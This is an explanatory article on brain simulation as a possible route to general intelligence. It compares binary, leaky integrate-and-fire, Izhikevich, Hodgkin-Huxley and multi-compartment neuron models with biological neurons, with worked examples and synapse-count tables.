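# Brain simulation as a path to general intelligence, and how simplified neuron models differ from biological neurons

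## What a brain simulation has to reproduce

A brain simulation is a computer model of all or part of a nervous system, built from model neurons and the connections between them. Neuroscientists use these simulations to test ideas about how brains work and hope to try out treatments on them. Some people also see them as a path to a machine with the general abilities of a human mind. They range from models of a worm's few hundred neurons to networks with as many neurons as a human brain, such as the 86-billion-neuron model that researchers at Fudan University in China ran in 2024. But Max Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers had to extrapolate the model's wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, five to ten times fewer than a real neuron has. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how much of a brain a model contains,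 and judging a model requires some knowledge of what real neurons do.

### From one neuron to the next

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives most of its inputs on branching extensions called dendrites and sends its output down a long fibre called the axon. Protein pumps in its membrane keep sodium concentrated outside the cell and potassium concentrated inside. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is roughly 70 millivolts lower than outside. Most neuron models mainly track this difference, called the membrane voltage.

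Ion channels, which are protein pores in the membrane, change the voltage. Many open or close in response to voltage or to a particular chemical. When incoming signals push the voltage up to about −50 millivolts, sodium channels begin to open. Positively charged sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more sodium channels. This feedback carries the voltage above zero in a fraction of a millisecond. The sodium channels then shut, slower potassium channels open, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls back. This brief, all-or-none pulse is called a spike, or action potential. A stronger input produces more spikes rather than bigger ones, and for a few milliseconds after each spike the next is harder to trigger.

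The spike travels down the axon because each stretch of membrane sets off the next. At the far end it reaches synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. There the voltage opens calcium channels, and the calcium that enters makes the neuron release small packets of a chemical transmitter into the narrow gap between the two cells. The transmitter binds to receptors on the receiving cell and opens ion channels. Glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter in the human brain, raises the receiving cell's voltage and makes a spike more likely. GABA, the main inhibitory one, usually holds the voltage down. A single synapse often shifts the voltage by less than a millivolt, so a cell normally needs many inputs close together in time before it fires. Release is also random, and at many synapses a good share of spikes release no transmitter.

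Most large simulations reduce this chain of events to one number per connection, the synaptic weight, which sets how strongly one model neuron affects another.

Not all signalling follows this pattern. Some neurons connect through gap junctions, channels that pass current directly between cells. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, only a few neurons in the worm *C. elegans* appear to spike, and its motor neurons seem to rely on graded changes in voltage instead. Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how neurons and synapses respond, often across a wide area. Activity also leaves lasting changes in synapses and cells, which neuroscientists call plasticity and regard as the basis of learning.

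### Neurons and synapses in five animals

Most work towards whole-brain models concerns five species. Except for the human synapse count, the rounded figures below come from the project website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | about 6,200 |
| Zebrafish, larva | about 100,000 | no total yet |
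| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | about 500 million per cubic millimetre |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | about 164 trillion in the neocortex alone |

For the mouse, only a density is available. Applying it to the whole brain, which is 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, would give a total of a little over 200 billion. This is a crude extrapolation because brain regions differ a good deal.

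The human figure is for the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It comes from *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), which reports an average over five young male brains, with a spread of about 17 per cent. *Aging and the human neocortex* gives a similar number, about 150 trillion, and BioNumbers' *Average number of synaptic connections each neocortical neuron has* gives roughly 7,000 synapses per neuron. Estimates for the whole brain run from 100 to 1,000 trillion, but the bottom of that range looks too low because the neocortex alone exceeds it.

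From small brains to large ones, the number of synapses grows much faster than the number of neurons. The worm has about 20 synapses per neuron, the fly about 360 and the human neocortex thousands, so most of what a modeller has to find out about a large brain is its wiring. A model could also match the total number of neurons in the human brain and still have the wrong number in every region. About 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up a tenth of its volume, and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex.

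### Simulation and emulation

In everyday use, "brain simulation" covers any computer model of a nervous system. A narrower sense goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In that sense, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes.

The roadmap also defines simulation and emulation formally. A brain has a state x(t) that changes by some rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t) and rule F. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once each state of the model has been paired with a state of the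 brain. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser test, in which the model's error stays below the brain's own noise and its behaviour is one the original could have shown.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely generate a false one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

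Even specialists use the term "brain simulation" loosely. Schons, who led the survey, calls language models widely successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. He told the Allen Institute, for *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, that they are brain simulators "in a sense", and in his essay on building brains he says that they are not. Each time, he describes them as reproducing some human behaviour with a different architecture. Since the label varies even when the description doesn't, it is more useful to ask what a given model reproduces than what its makers call it.

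### How much detail counts as an emulation

Every emulation reproduces a brain at some chosen level of detail. For example, a network could reproduce the causes of brain activity at the level of spikes and ignore everything that happens inside a synapse. To compare these choices, Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on several scales, which use a few terms common in the field. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. A point neuron has no spatial extent, so all its inputs meet in one place. The most common kind is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, which adds up its inputs as a voltage that leaks away over time and resets after reaching a threshold. A multi-compartment neuron is made of electrically linked pieces that follow the cell's branching shape.

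| | Least biological | Second step | Third step | Most biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | random or artificial | simple statistical rules | complex statistical rules or a partial connectome | complete, verified connectome |
| Neuron model | unspecified | units with no spikes | point neurons | multi-compartment neurons |
| Cell types | one | excitatory and inhibitory | subclasses of these | diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells |
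| Plasticity | none | limited, such as short-term changes | more extensive, such as rules based on spike timing | full, with growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | none | one modulator | several | interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | none, or only "before" and "after" | hundreds of milliseconds or slower | the timescale of spikes | microseconds or faster |

A further scale measures coverage, from a small circuit up to the whole body.

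Under the criteria on the project website, a "minimal brain emulation" must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes. It does not need the top mark in every category. Plasticity and neuromodulation are not required, so a model with frozen synapses that cannot form new memories could qualify. A model that qualifies is not necessarily accurate, because faithfulness is measured separately, by how well the model's predictions match the animal. Schons's guide describes a much stricter standard, the "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds multi-compartment neurons, full plasticity, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body.

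The survey gives two thresholds for a "whole brain" simulation. The full text requires 90 per cent of the neurons, while the website requires 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. The best-known fruit fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, has a little over 127,000 of the fly's 140,000 neurons. That is about 91 per cent, which meets the first threshold but not the second. This report uses the 90 per cent threshold.

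Sandberg and Bostrom approached the same problem with a single scale of eleven levels. Level 1 models only high-level information processing, as in classic AI, level 2 the connections between brain regions, and level 3 the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 adds individual spikes and includes LIF networks. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages within the cell, usually with multi-compartment neurons. Level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and metabolites, and level 7 adds proteins and gene activity. Levels 8 and 9 add the states of protein complexes and their positions in the cell, level 10 the random behaviour of single molecules, and level 11 quantum interactions. Computing demands rise steeply with the level of detail, but the understanding required falls, because basic mechanics is better understood than the function of a brain area.

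A simulation can leave out the brain's finer details only if the brain has what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that the small scale affects the large one only in ways that a simple rule captures. Computers have this property, so engineers can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations without following the electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it. Brains might have a cut-off at the synapse, for example, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry. But experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into changes in behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off at any practicable level.

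At the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants expected levels 4 to 6 to suffice. Two were more hopeful about higher-level models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. This was an informal poll of a small invited group, so the answers are only informed guesses. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail among the field's central unresolved questions.

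### Three routes to general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform the wide range of cognitive tasks that people can. This definition does not require a system to be conscious. Brain simulation might lead to general intelligence in three different ways.

One goal is to copy a particular person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom call the result an individual brain emulation and expect it to keep most of that person's memories and skills. The emulation would have the person's intelligence from the start, but this goal requires the most data. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* stresses that a general model is no use for this purpose without the specific wiring of that person's brain. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a related idea, the "digital twin brain", as a model of one specific person that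 researchers keep updating with new measurements. Existing twins reproduce only selected features of a brain and fall far short of an emulation.

Another goal is to build a generic human-like brain, which the roadmap calls a species-generic emulation. It would show the full range of typical human behaviour and learning capacity without being a copy of any particular person. Statistical knowledge of human wiring, pooled from many brains, might be enough to build it. But the model would have to learn language and everything else that people learn, so it would need the plasticity that a minimal brain emulation can omit.

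Researchers could also extract principles from brains and use them in other AI systems. The Allen Institute suggests that brain emulation may lead to AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy. This doesn't require a complete simulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial progress is the more likely outcome of emulation research and the one that would contribute to ordinary AI.

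Either kind of emulation could in principle work without anyone understanding how the brain produces intelligence, provided that it reproduced the parts and their interactions correctly. Extracting principles from the brain requires that understanding, but doesn't require reproducing most of the parts.

### Questions for any claimed brain simulation

1. Is each model neuron simply on or off?
2. If the neurons spike, do they have dendrites, or do all inputs meet at one point?
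3. Does the wiring come from a connectome, from statistics or from guesswork, and how many synapses per neuron did the modellers keep?
4. Does information lie in the timing of single spikes, in firing rates, or in the joint activity of many neurons?
5. What can change while the model runs, and does it include neuromodulators and non-neuronal cells?
6. How large was the simulation, how long did it run, and how far behind real time?
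7. Which measurements from a living animal did it match, and had the modellers already used those measurements to tune it?
8. Would a faithful version be able to learn and do what people can?
9. Could it arrive before other forms of AI reach the same abilities, or would it mainly speed them up?

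## Modelling a neuron as an on/off switch

The simplest neuron model is the binary neuron, which is either on or off, usually written as 1 or 0. It has no shape and no voltage that builds up over time. Most current brain simulations use more detailed models, but much of the theory of large neural networks began with binary neurons. Modellers can also use them to gauge how much biology they can remove before a network stops behaving like a brain.

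### The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

The model goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They assumed that a neuron either fires or doesn't, that a fixed number of its synapses must be active at nearly the same time to make it fire, and that the only delay that matters is the one at the synapse. They also assumed that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing altogether, and that the wiring never changes. In modern notation, the state x of neuron i at the next time step is

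x_i(t+1) = 1 if Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) ≥ θ_i and no inhibitory input to i is active at time t; otherwise x_i(t+1) = 0.

Here w_ij is the number of excitatory synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and θ_i is the threshold. One time step is one synaptic delay, which they put at more than half a millisecond.

Suppose that neuron C receives one excitatory synapse from A and one from B, and has a threshold of 2. It then computes the logical operation AND:

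| A now | B now | Sum of inputs to C | C at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold to 1 turns C into an OR unit. If the synapse from B is inhibitory instead, C computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such units, without loops, can compute any logical rule about inputs over a limited stretch of the past, provided the rule never requires a neuron to fire when all the inputs have been silent. One of their examples was an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin very briefly. In their network, the "heat" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago, while the "cold" neuron fires only after two consecutive steps of cold.

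The all-or-none spike made this model plausible. If spikes don't vary in size, all you can record about a neuron at a given instant is whether it fired, which is either true or false. In another essay, McCulloch described the brain as a logical machine whose relays have only two states, "pulse or no pulse". But he conceded that neurons' ability to work as relays "says nothing of coding". A pulse could be a complete message or one of hundreds that only mean something together.

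McCulloch and Pitts also knew that activity changes a neuron's threshold and that learning changes its connections. They showed that any network with such changes has an equivalent imaginary network whose thresholds and connections stay fixed. For example, loops of extra neurons that inhibit a cell after it fires can replace a temporary rise in its threshold. But they stressed that the equivalence was not a "factual explanation" of what happens in the brain. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the imaginary network would simulate the real one without emulating it.

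In *The Computer and the Brain*, left unfinished at his death in 1957, the mathematician John von Neumann called the nervous system digital only "prima facie". He thought that a neuron's response might depend on the location of its active synapses as well as their number. He also noted that inputs can add up even when they arrive at slightly different times, and that some cells in the visual system respond to changes in light rather than to its level. If the pattern of active synapses matters, he argued, the brain's basic working parts are synapses rather than neurons, which would raise the number of parts by a factor of 10 to 100. He also had doubts about comparing the nervous system's code to a computer's. Nerves often signal the strength of a stimulus by how frequently they fire, which he estimated gives a precision of only two or three decimal places. Losing a pulse does less damage to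 such a code than losing a digit can do to a number in a computer. Von Neumann did not claim to have refuted the switch model, and he allowed that the complications might have no function.

### Memory in a network of switches

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used binary neurons to model memory. His network has connections running in both directions between neurons. Each neuron reconsiders its state at random moments, turning on if its weighted input is above a threshold (normally zero) and off if it is below. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield set the weight between neurons i and j to

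w_ij = Σ_s (2x_i^s − 1)(2x_j^s − 1),

where x_i^s is the state of neuron i in pattern s. Each pattern therefore adds 1 to the weight if the two neurons are in the same state, and subtracts 1 if they are in different states. The weights are the same in both directions, and no neuron connects to itself.

The network recalls a stored pattern by changing state until it reaches that pattern. Hopfield defined a quantity that resembles energy in physics, E = −½ Σ w_ij x_i x_j, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j. E falls whenever a neuron changes state under the rule, so the network eventually reaches a state where changing any single neuron can't lower E. If there aren't too many stored patterns, most of them are such states. A network that starts with a partial or damaged memory therefore tends to move towards the complete one.

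Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 neurons. When the 30-neuron network stored five patterns and started with up to five neurons wrong, it reached the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time. The 100-neuron network recalled five patterns almost perfectly. With 15 patterns, only about half were recalled with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into very different states. The storage limit was about 0.15 patterns per neuron. Real synaptic connections are not generally equally strong in both directions, but when Hopfield gave the 30-neuron network random, unequal weights, it still usually settled into a stable state.

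"On" means something different in Hopfield's model than in the 1943 model. For Hopfield, 1 stands for a neuron firing at its maximum rate, so a single 1 covers a whole run of spikes. He justified this by assuming that a short-term average of the firing rate often carries the information. He later reported in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (1984) that neurons with continuously varying outputs behave in much the same way. This kind of memory therefore doesn't depend on the neurons being binary, which makes it more likely that something like it could work in a brain.

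### Irregular firing in the cortex

Binary neurons also helped to explain why neurons in the cortex fire so irregularly. *Balanced neural architecture and the idling brain* gives around 1,000 as the number of inputs a cortical neuron receives from other cortical neurons. The sum of so many independent inputs should be nearly constant, so the neuron should fire at regular intervals or not at all. But recordings show low firing rates with almost random timing.

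Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky proposed a solution in *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (1996). Their model is a large, sparse, random network of excitatory and inhibitory binary neurons that update at random times. Each neuron has K inputs of each kind. If each input had a strength of 1/K of the threshold, the random fluctuations in their sum would be on the order of 1/√K of the threshold, or about 3 per cent for K = 1,000. In the model, each input instead has a strength of about 1/√K of the threshold, so the total excitation is about √K, or some 30, times the threshold, and so is the total inhibition. The two nearly cancel, leaving fluctuations about as large as the threshold, and the neuron fires whenever a fluctuation carries its total input over the threshold.

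The network finds this balance without any fine tuning. If the neurons become too active, inhibition increases and reduces their activity. In a longer treatment, *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits*, van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky found that the model also reproduces other features of the cortex: nearly random timing, weak correlations between cells, and a wide spread of activity in which a few cells are far more active than the rest. The network also responds to a change in its input faster than a single neuron can integrate its own inputs.

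Experiments support a good part of this theory. According to *Asynchronous and Coherent Dynamics in Balanced Excitatory-Inhibitory Spiking Networks*, Barral and Reyes confirmed the predicted scaling of synaptic strength, along with many other key predictions, in neurons grown in a dish. *The Dynamics of Balanced Spiking Neuronal Networks Under Poisson Drive* cites observations of balanced inputs in slices of ferret cortex. The theory puts a neuron's average voltage close to the threshold, but *The Spectrum of Asynchronous Dynamics in Spiking Networks* cites recordings from awake rodents that show several kinds of irregular activity, each with a different average voltage. Explaining irregular firing is also easier than building a network that fires irregularly and does something useful. *Balanced state of networks of winner-take-all units* describes combining irregular firing with flexible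 collective activity as a continuing challenge for modellers.

### When binary and spiking networks agree

A result from a binary network is more useful if it also holds for more realistic neurons. In *A unified view on weakly correlated recurrent networks*, Grytskyy, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2013) tested whether this was the case by comparing covariances in binary networks with those in networks of leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. Covariances measure how far two neurons tend to be active together beyond what their average activity would predict.

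They first worked out the network's average activity. They then replaced each neuron's curved response to its input with a straight line, whose slope depends on the average activity and on how much the input fluctuates. Both kinds of network then reduce to the same type of equation,

τ dr/dt = −r(t) + W r(t − d) + noise,

where r is the list of the neurons' activities, τ is the time over which activity decays, W contains the effective weights and d is the synaptic delay. The only structural difference is where the noise enters. In the binary network it is added to each neuron's input, and in the LIF network to its output, which is what the other neurons receive. The predicted covariances agreed well with direct simulations of both.

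The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) and binary models correspond only when the network fires irregularly and without strong synchrony, correlations are weak, and fluctuations are small enough for a straight line to approximate each neuron's response to its input well. The modeller also has to convert the weights and noise from one model to the other, so replacing each LIF neuron with a switch and keeping everything else the same would not work. Where these conditions hold, both models produce the same rhythms when inhibition arrives with a delay, but they still differ in fine timing. In the LIF network the covariance jumps exactly one synaptic delay after a spike, while in the binary network the effect is spread over time because each neuron responds only at its next random update.

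Binary networks and networks of leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons can also react differently to a small disturbance. Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme (2013), in *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?*, note that flipping one neuron in the balanced binary network makes its activity diverge faster than exponentially from what it would have been. But flipping a neuron is the smallest change a binary network allows, whereas an LIF neuron's voltage can change by any amount. They proved that in LIF networks with only inhibitory connections and very fast synapses, small changes in spike times do not grow, even though the firing looks just as irregular. Slower synapses or enough excitatory connections made these networks chaotic. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (2010) found chaos even in purely inhibitory networks of theta neurons, another simple spiking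 model. Two models can therefore match the same recorded firing statistics but differ in whether one extra spike changes all later activity. This difference affects how closely an emulation could follow the original brain.

### What the switch leaves out

A binary neuron has no voltage below the threshold. If its threshold is 100 inputs, 99 inputs have the same effect as none, and nothing carries over to the next step. A real neuron that received 99 would stay close to firing for several milliseconds, and one more input during that time could make it fire.

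A basic binary neuron also lacks adaptation and bursts. Many real neurons fire rapidly when a stimulus begins and then slow down, even though the stimulus hasn't changed. The binary neuron always gives the same response to the same input. Some real neurons also fire bursts, which are clusters of spikes a few milliseconds apart. A burst can affect the receiving cell differently from a single spike, but a model that only records "active" represents both the same way.

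Some neurons don't fit the on/off description at all. The light-sensitive cells of the eye signal through graded changes in voltage, and the motor neurons of *C. elegans* seem to do the same. A switch can represent only whether such a signal is above some level.

Synapses are unreliable too, and a random update rule doesn't fully capture this. The rule makes the whole neuron noisy, so every target receives the same random output. In a brain, transmitter release can fail at one synapse and succeed at another, so a single spike may reach only some of its targets.

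The loss of spike timing is the easiest to put a number on. Suppose that in each millisecond a neuron has a 1 per cent chance of firing, independently of what it did before, so that it averages 10 spikes a second. An observer divides time into bins and writes down 1 for any bin with a spike and 0 for the rest. If a bin contains a spike with probability p, it can carry at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

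With 1 ms bins, p is 0.01 and H is about 0.081 bits. There are 1,000 bins in a second, so the limit is about 81 bits a second. With 20 ms bins, the chance of at least one spike is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18, and H is about 0.68 bits. There are only 50 of these bins in a second, so the limit falls to about 34 bits a second. Counting the spikes in each 20 ms bin would raise it only to about 39 bits a second, because most of the loss comes from no longer knowing when in the bin a spike occurred.

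These figures are upper limits, and they don't show that the brain uses the extra 47 bits. *Balanced Active Core in Heterogeneous Neuronal Networks* cites studies that treat irregular timing as mostly noise and others that find specific information in it. A binary model with long time steps discards fine timing, so it loses very little if that timing is noise but loses information if it isn't. The model can therefore be adequate or badly wrong, depending on the length of its time step and what the neurons it represents are signalling.

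### Binary synapses and binary activations

In some systems, "binary" describes the synapses rather than the neurons. A binary synapse is a connection whose strength can take only two values, and it can connect neurons of any type. Hopfield tested binary synapses in his memory network by keeping only the sign of each weight, so that every connection was either +1 or −1. To keep errors at the same level, he had to make a fairly modest reduction in the number of stored patterns, to 2/π of the original, or about 64 per cent.

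IBM's TrueNorth chip, announced in 2014, has about a million model neurons and 256 million synapses. IBM also simulated much larger networks of this design on a supercomputer. The chip uses a single bit to record whether each possible connection exists, but its neurons are not binary. They are a variant of the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) model. The connections also vary in strength, because each incoming line belongs to one of four types and each neuron assigns its own weight to each type.

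Some artificial neural networks use binary activations, meaning that each unit passes only +1 or −1 to the next layer, which saves memory and computation. The mathematics is close to that of a McCulloch-Pitts neuron, but in an ordinary layered network the value is one step in a calculation and does not represent a spike at a particular time. Engineers judge these networks by how well they perform a task, so good performance is no evidence that real neurons work as switches.

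## Modelling a neuron as a spiking point, and what dendrites add

Unlike the on/off switch, the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron has a voltage that changes between spikes. Many large simulations use it, including Shiu and colleagues' fruit fly model. But it is still a point neuron. *Neuronify*, a paper about a teaching simulator, explains that the LIF model assumes the cell body and the dendrites all have the same voltage. Neuroscientists disagree about how much this assumption matters.

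### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The model treats the membrane as an electrical circuit, with a capacitor that stores charge and a resistor through which the charge leaks away. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* traces the idea to Louis Lapicque, who stimulated the sciatic nerves of frogs and in 1907 related their responses to such a circuit. Without the leak, a model neuron would store every small input indefinitely, so two inputs an hour apart would add up just as well as two a millisecond apart.

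If v is the voltage above its resting value, the equation is

τ dv/dt = −v + R I(t).

Here I is the input current, R is the membrane resistance, and τ is the membrane time constant, which sets how fast the voltage v decays. With no input, v falls to about 37 per cent of its value in one time constant. When v reaches the threshold θ, the model records a spike without simulating its shape, then resets v to zero and holds it there for a short refractory period, t_ref.

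If the input is steady, RI is the level at which the voltage would settle if there were no threshold. After a reset, the voltage climbs towards that level as v(t) = RI(1 − e^(−t/τ)). Setting v equal to θ gives the time the neuron needs to reach threshold, so its firing rate is

f = 1 / (t_ref + τ ln[RI / (RI − θ)]).

Suppose τ is 20 ms, the threshold is 15 mV above rest, the refractory period is 2 ms and the steady drive RI is 20 mV. The voltage takes 20 × ln(20/5), or 27.7 ms, to reach threshold. Adding the refractory period gives 29.7 ms between spikes, or about 34 spikes a second. A drive of 30 mV raises the rate to about 63 a second. With a drive of 14 mV, the voltage levels off 1 mV short of the threshold and the neuron never fires. But inputs in the cortex fluctuate, so a neuron with an average drive of 14 mV would still fire at irregular moments, much as in van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's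 balanced networks.

The timing of inputs now matters as well as their number. If a neuron has a time constant of 10 ms and the same threshold, and each input instantly raises its voltage by 6 mV, three inputs arriving together raise it by 18 mV and cause a spike. If they arrive 15 ms apart, only e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent, of the voltage remains when the next one arrives. The voltage then peaks at 6, 7.3 and 7.6 mV, and the neuron doesn't fire. Three evenly spaced inputs make it fire only if the gaps between them are no longer than about 2 ms.

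The plain LIF neuron still forgets its own history at every reset, so it lacks adaptation and bursts, just as the binary neuron does.

### Richer neuron models

The remedy that takes the least computation is to add a second variable that tracks recent spikes. For example, each spike can raise the threshold by a few millivolts, with the increase fading over tens or hundreds of milliseconds. A neuron that has just fired several times is then harder to trigger, so its firing slows.

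Eugene Izhikevich's model (2003) also has two variables but produces a much wider range of firing patterns. *Statistical complexity is maximized in a small-world brain*, which uses the model, gives its equations as

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

with the rule that when v reaches 30 mV, v resets to c and u increases by d. Here v is the membrane voltage in millivolts, and u is a recovery variable that pulls the voltage back down. The squared term makes the voltage shoot upwards once it has risen far enough, so the 30 mV limit marks the top of the spike rather than the threshold for starting one. By changing only a, b, c and d, a modeller can make the neuron fire regularly, in bursts or in rapid chatter. But no term stands for a particular ion channel, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the model's behaviour can change with the length of the time step.

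Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner's adaptive exponential model, published in 2005, uses an exponential term instead of the squared one. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, note that an exponential can be a better match than a squared term for measurements of how spikes begin. The model's firing also adapts, because it includes a slow current that depends on the voltage and recent spikes.

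In all these models, a rule resets the neuron after each spike. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley removed the need for one in 1952 by modelling the ion channels that they had studied in the giant axon of the squid:

C dV/dt = −g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L) + I.

C is the membrane's capacitance. The three terms after the equals sign are the currents through the sodium channels, the potassium channels and the leak. For each current, g is the maximum conductance and E is the voltage at which the current reverses direction. The variables m, h and n move between 0 and 1 as the voltage changes. They reproduce the sequence behind a real spike, in which the sodium channels open quickly (m), then shut (h) while the potassium channels open (n).

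This detail lets a modeller represent interventions that simpler models can't. To simulate a drug that blocks half the potassium channels, for example, the modeller halves g_K. *How good are neuron models* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) points out that threshold models such as the LIF neuron can't predict the effects of temperature, chemical changes or drugs acting on ion channels. Researchers who want to test such drugs on a simulated brain therefore need models with ion channels, even if simpler models predict spikes equally well.

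A Hodgkin-Huxley model can still treat the neuron as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into pieces and applies equations of this kind to each one. Neighbouring pieces exchange a current G(V₂ − V₁), where G is the conductance between them and V₁ and V₂ are their voltages, so a signal that starts far out on a dendrite shrinks and spreads out in time on its way to the cell body. Each piece can also have its own mix of ion channels.

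The table gives approximate computing costs. The figures for the LIF, Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Model | Variables per neuron | Main addition | Operations per simulated millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 1 | voltage between spikes | 4–40 |
| Izhikevich | 2 | adaptation and bursts | 10–40 if run coarsely, up to thousands if run accurately |
| Adaptive exponential | 2 | more realistic start of the spike | similar to Izhikevich, plus the cost of an exponential |
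| Hodgkin-Huxley | 4 or more | ion channels and spike shape | a few hundred to well over a thousand |
| Multi-compartment | several per compartment | dendrites | roughly the Hodgkin-Huxley cost times the number of compartments |

Some models have thousands of compartments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may often be enough to capture how the cell body and dendrites interact. Networks of detailed cells are slow to run. According to Bossard and colleagues, simulating ten minutes of activity in one model of rat sensory cortex takes about six days on clusters of 120 CPUs, more than 800 times slower than real time. Researchers have nevertheless simulated a whole mouse cortex with multi-compartment neurons on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

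Detailed neuron models are also harder to fit to data. *Can We Predict Every Spike?* (Naud and Gerstner, 2012) describes a modelling competition in which the simplest models had five parameters and the most detailed had close to a hundred. Very different parameter settings can produce similar voltages, so a good fit doesn't prove that a model has the right ion channels in the right places. *Single-neuron models linking electrophysiology, morphology, and transcriptomics across cortical cell types* (2022) describes an automated method that generated 9,200 detailed models from experiments on 230 mouse neurons, an average of 40 models per cell.

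Modellers could in principle simulate a neuron's individual atoms. But atomic simulations typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open or close. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect atomic simulations to help set the parameters of simpler neuron models rather than to simulate brains directly.

### Predicting the spikes of recorded neurons

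In 2009 the International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility ran a competition to find out which models best predict when a real neuron will fire. In the main tests, experimenters injected the same fluctuating current several times into neurons in slices of brain tissue. Competitors could fit their models to the spikes from the first 38 seconds, then had to predict the spikes in the next 22 seconds from the current alone.

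The score counted a predicted spike as correct if it fell within 4 ms of a real one, and was corrected for chance matches. Suppose a neuron and a model each fire 100 times in 20 seconds, and 70 of these spikes match. A model firing at random at the same rate would get about four matches, so the score is (70 − 4)/(100 − 4), or 0.69. Real neurons also respond slightly differently each time they receive the same current. If two of the neuron's own responses score 0.8 against each other, no model can be expected to score higher. The model has then predicted 0.69/0.8, or 86 per cent, of the predictable spikes.

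On this scale, the winning model, a LIF neuron with a moving threshold, reached 76 per cent for a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex. A plain LIF neuron could reach at most 38 per cent on the same task. The winners had to search for only three parameters, fewer than any other entrant. These set how much each spike raised three parts of the threshold, which faded over 10, 50 and 200 ms. Naud and Gerstner think that adaptation was perhaps the most important ingredient of a good prediction, and Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues (2008) drew a similar lesson from earlier rounds of the competition.

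The scores varied with the cell and the stimulus:

| Test | Stimulus | Score reached (share of predictable spikes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | randomly fluctuating current | 82% |
| 2008 | fluctuating excitatory and inhibitory conductances | 91% |
| 2009, pyramidal cell | current imitating six groups of input neurons with changing firing rates | 76% |
| 2009, fast-spiking inhibitory cell | injected current | about 100% |
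| 2009, pyramidal cell with two electrodes | current into both the cell body and a dendrite | 84% |

Very few competitors used detailed biophysical models, perhaps because these are difficult to fit. One detailed model arrived after the deadline and would have ranked third. Simple models therefore performed at least as well in practice, but we can't tell from the competition how well a detailed model would do with the right parameters.

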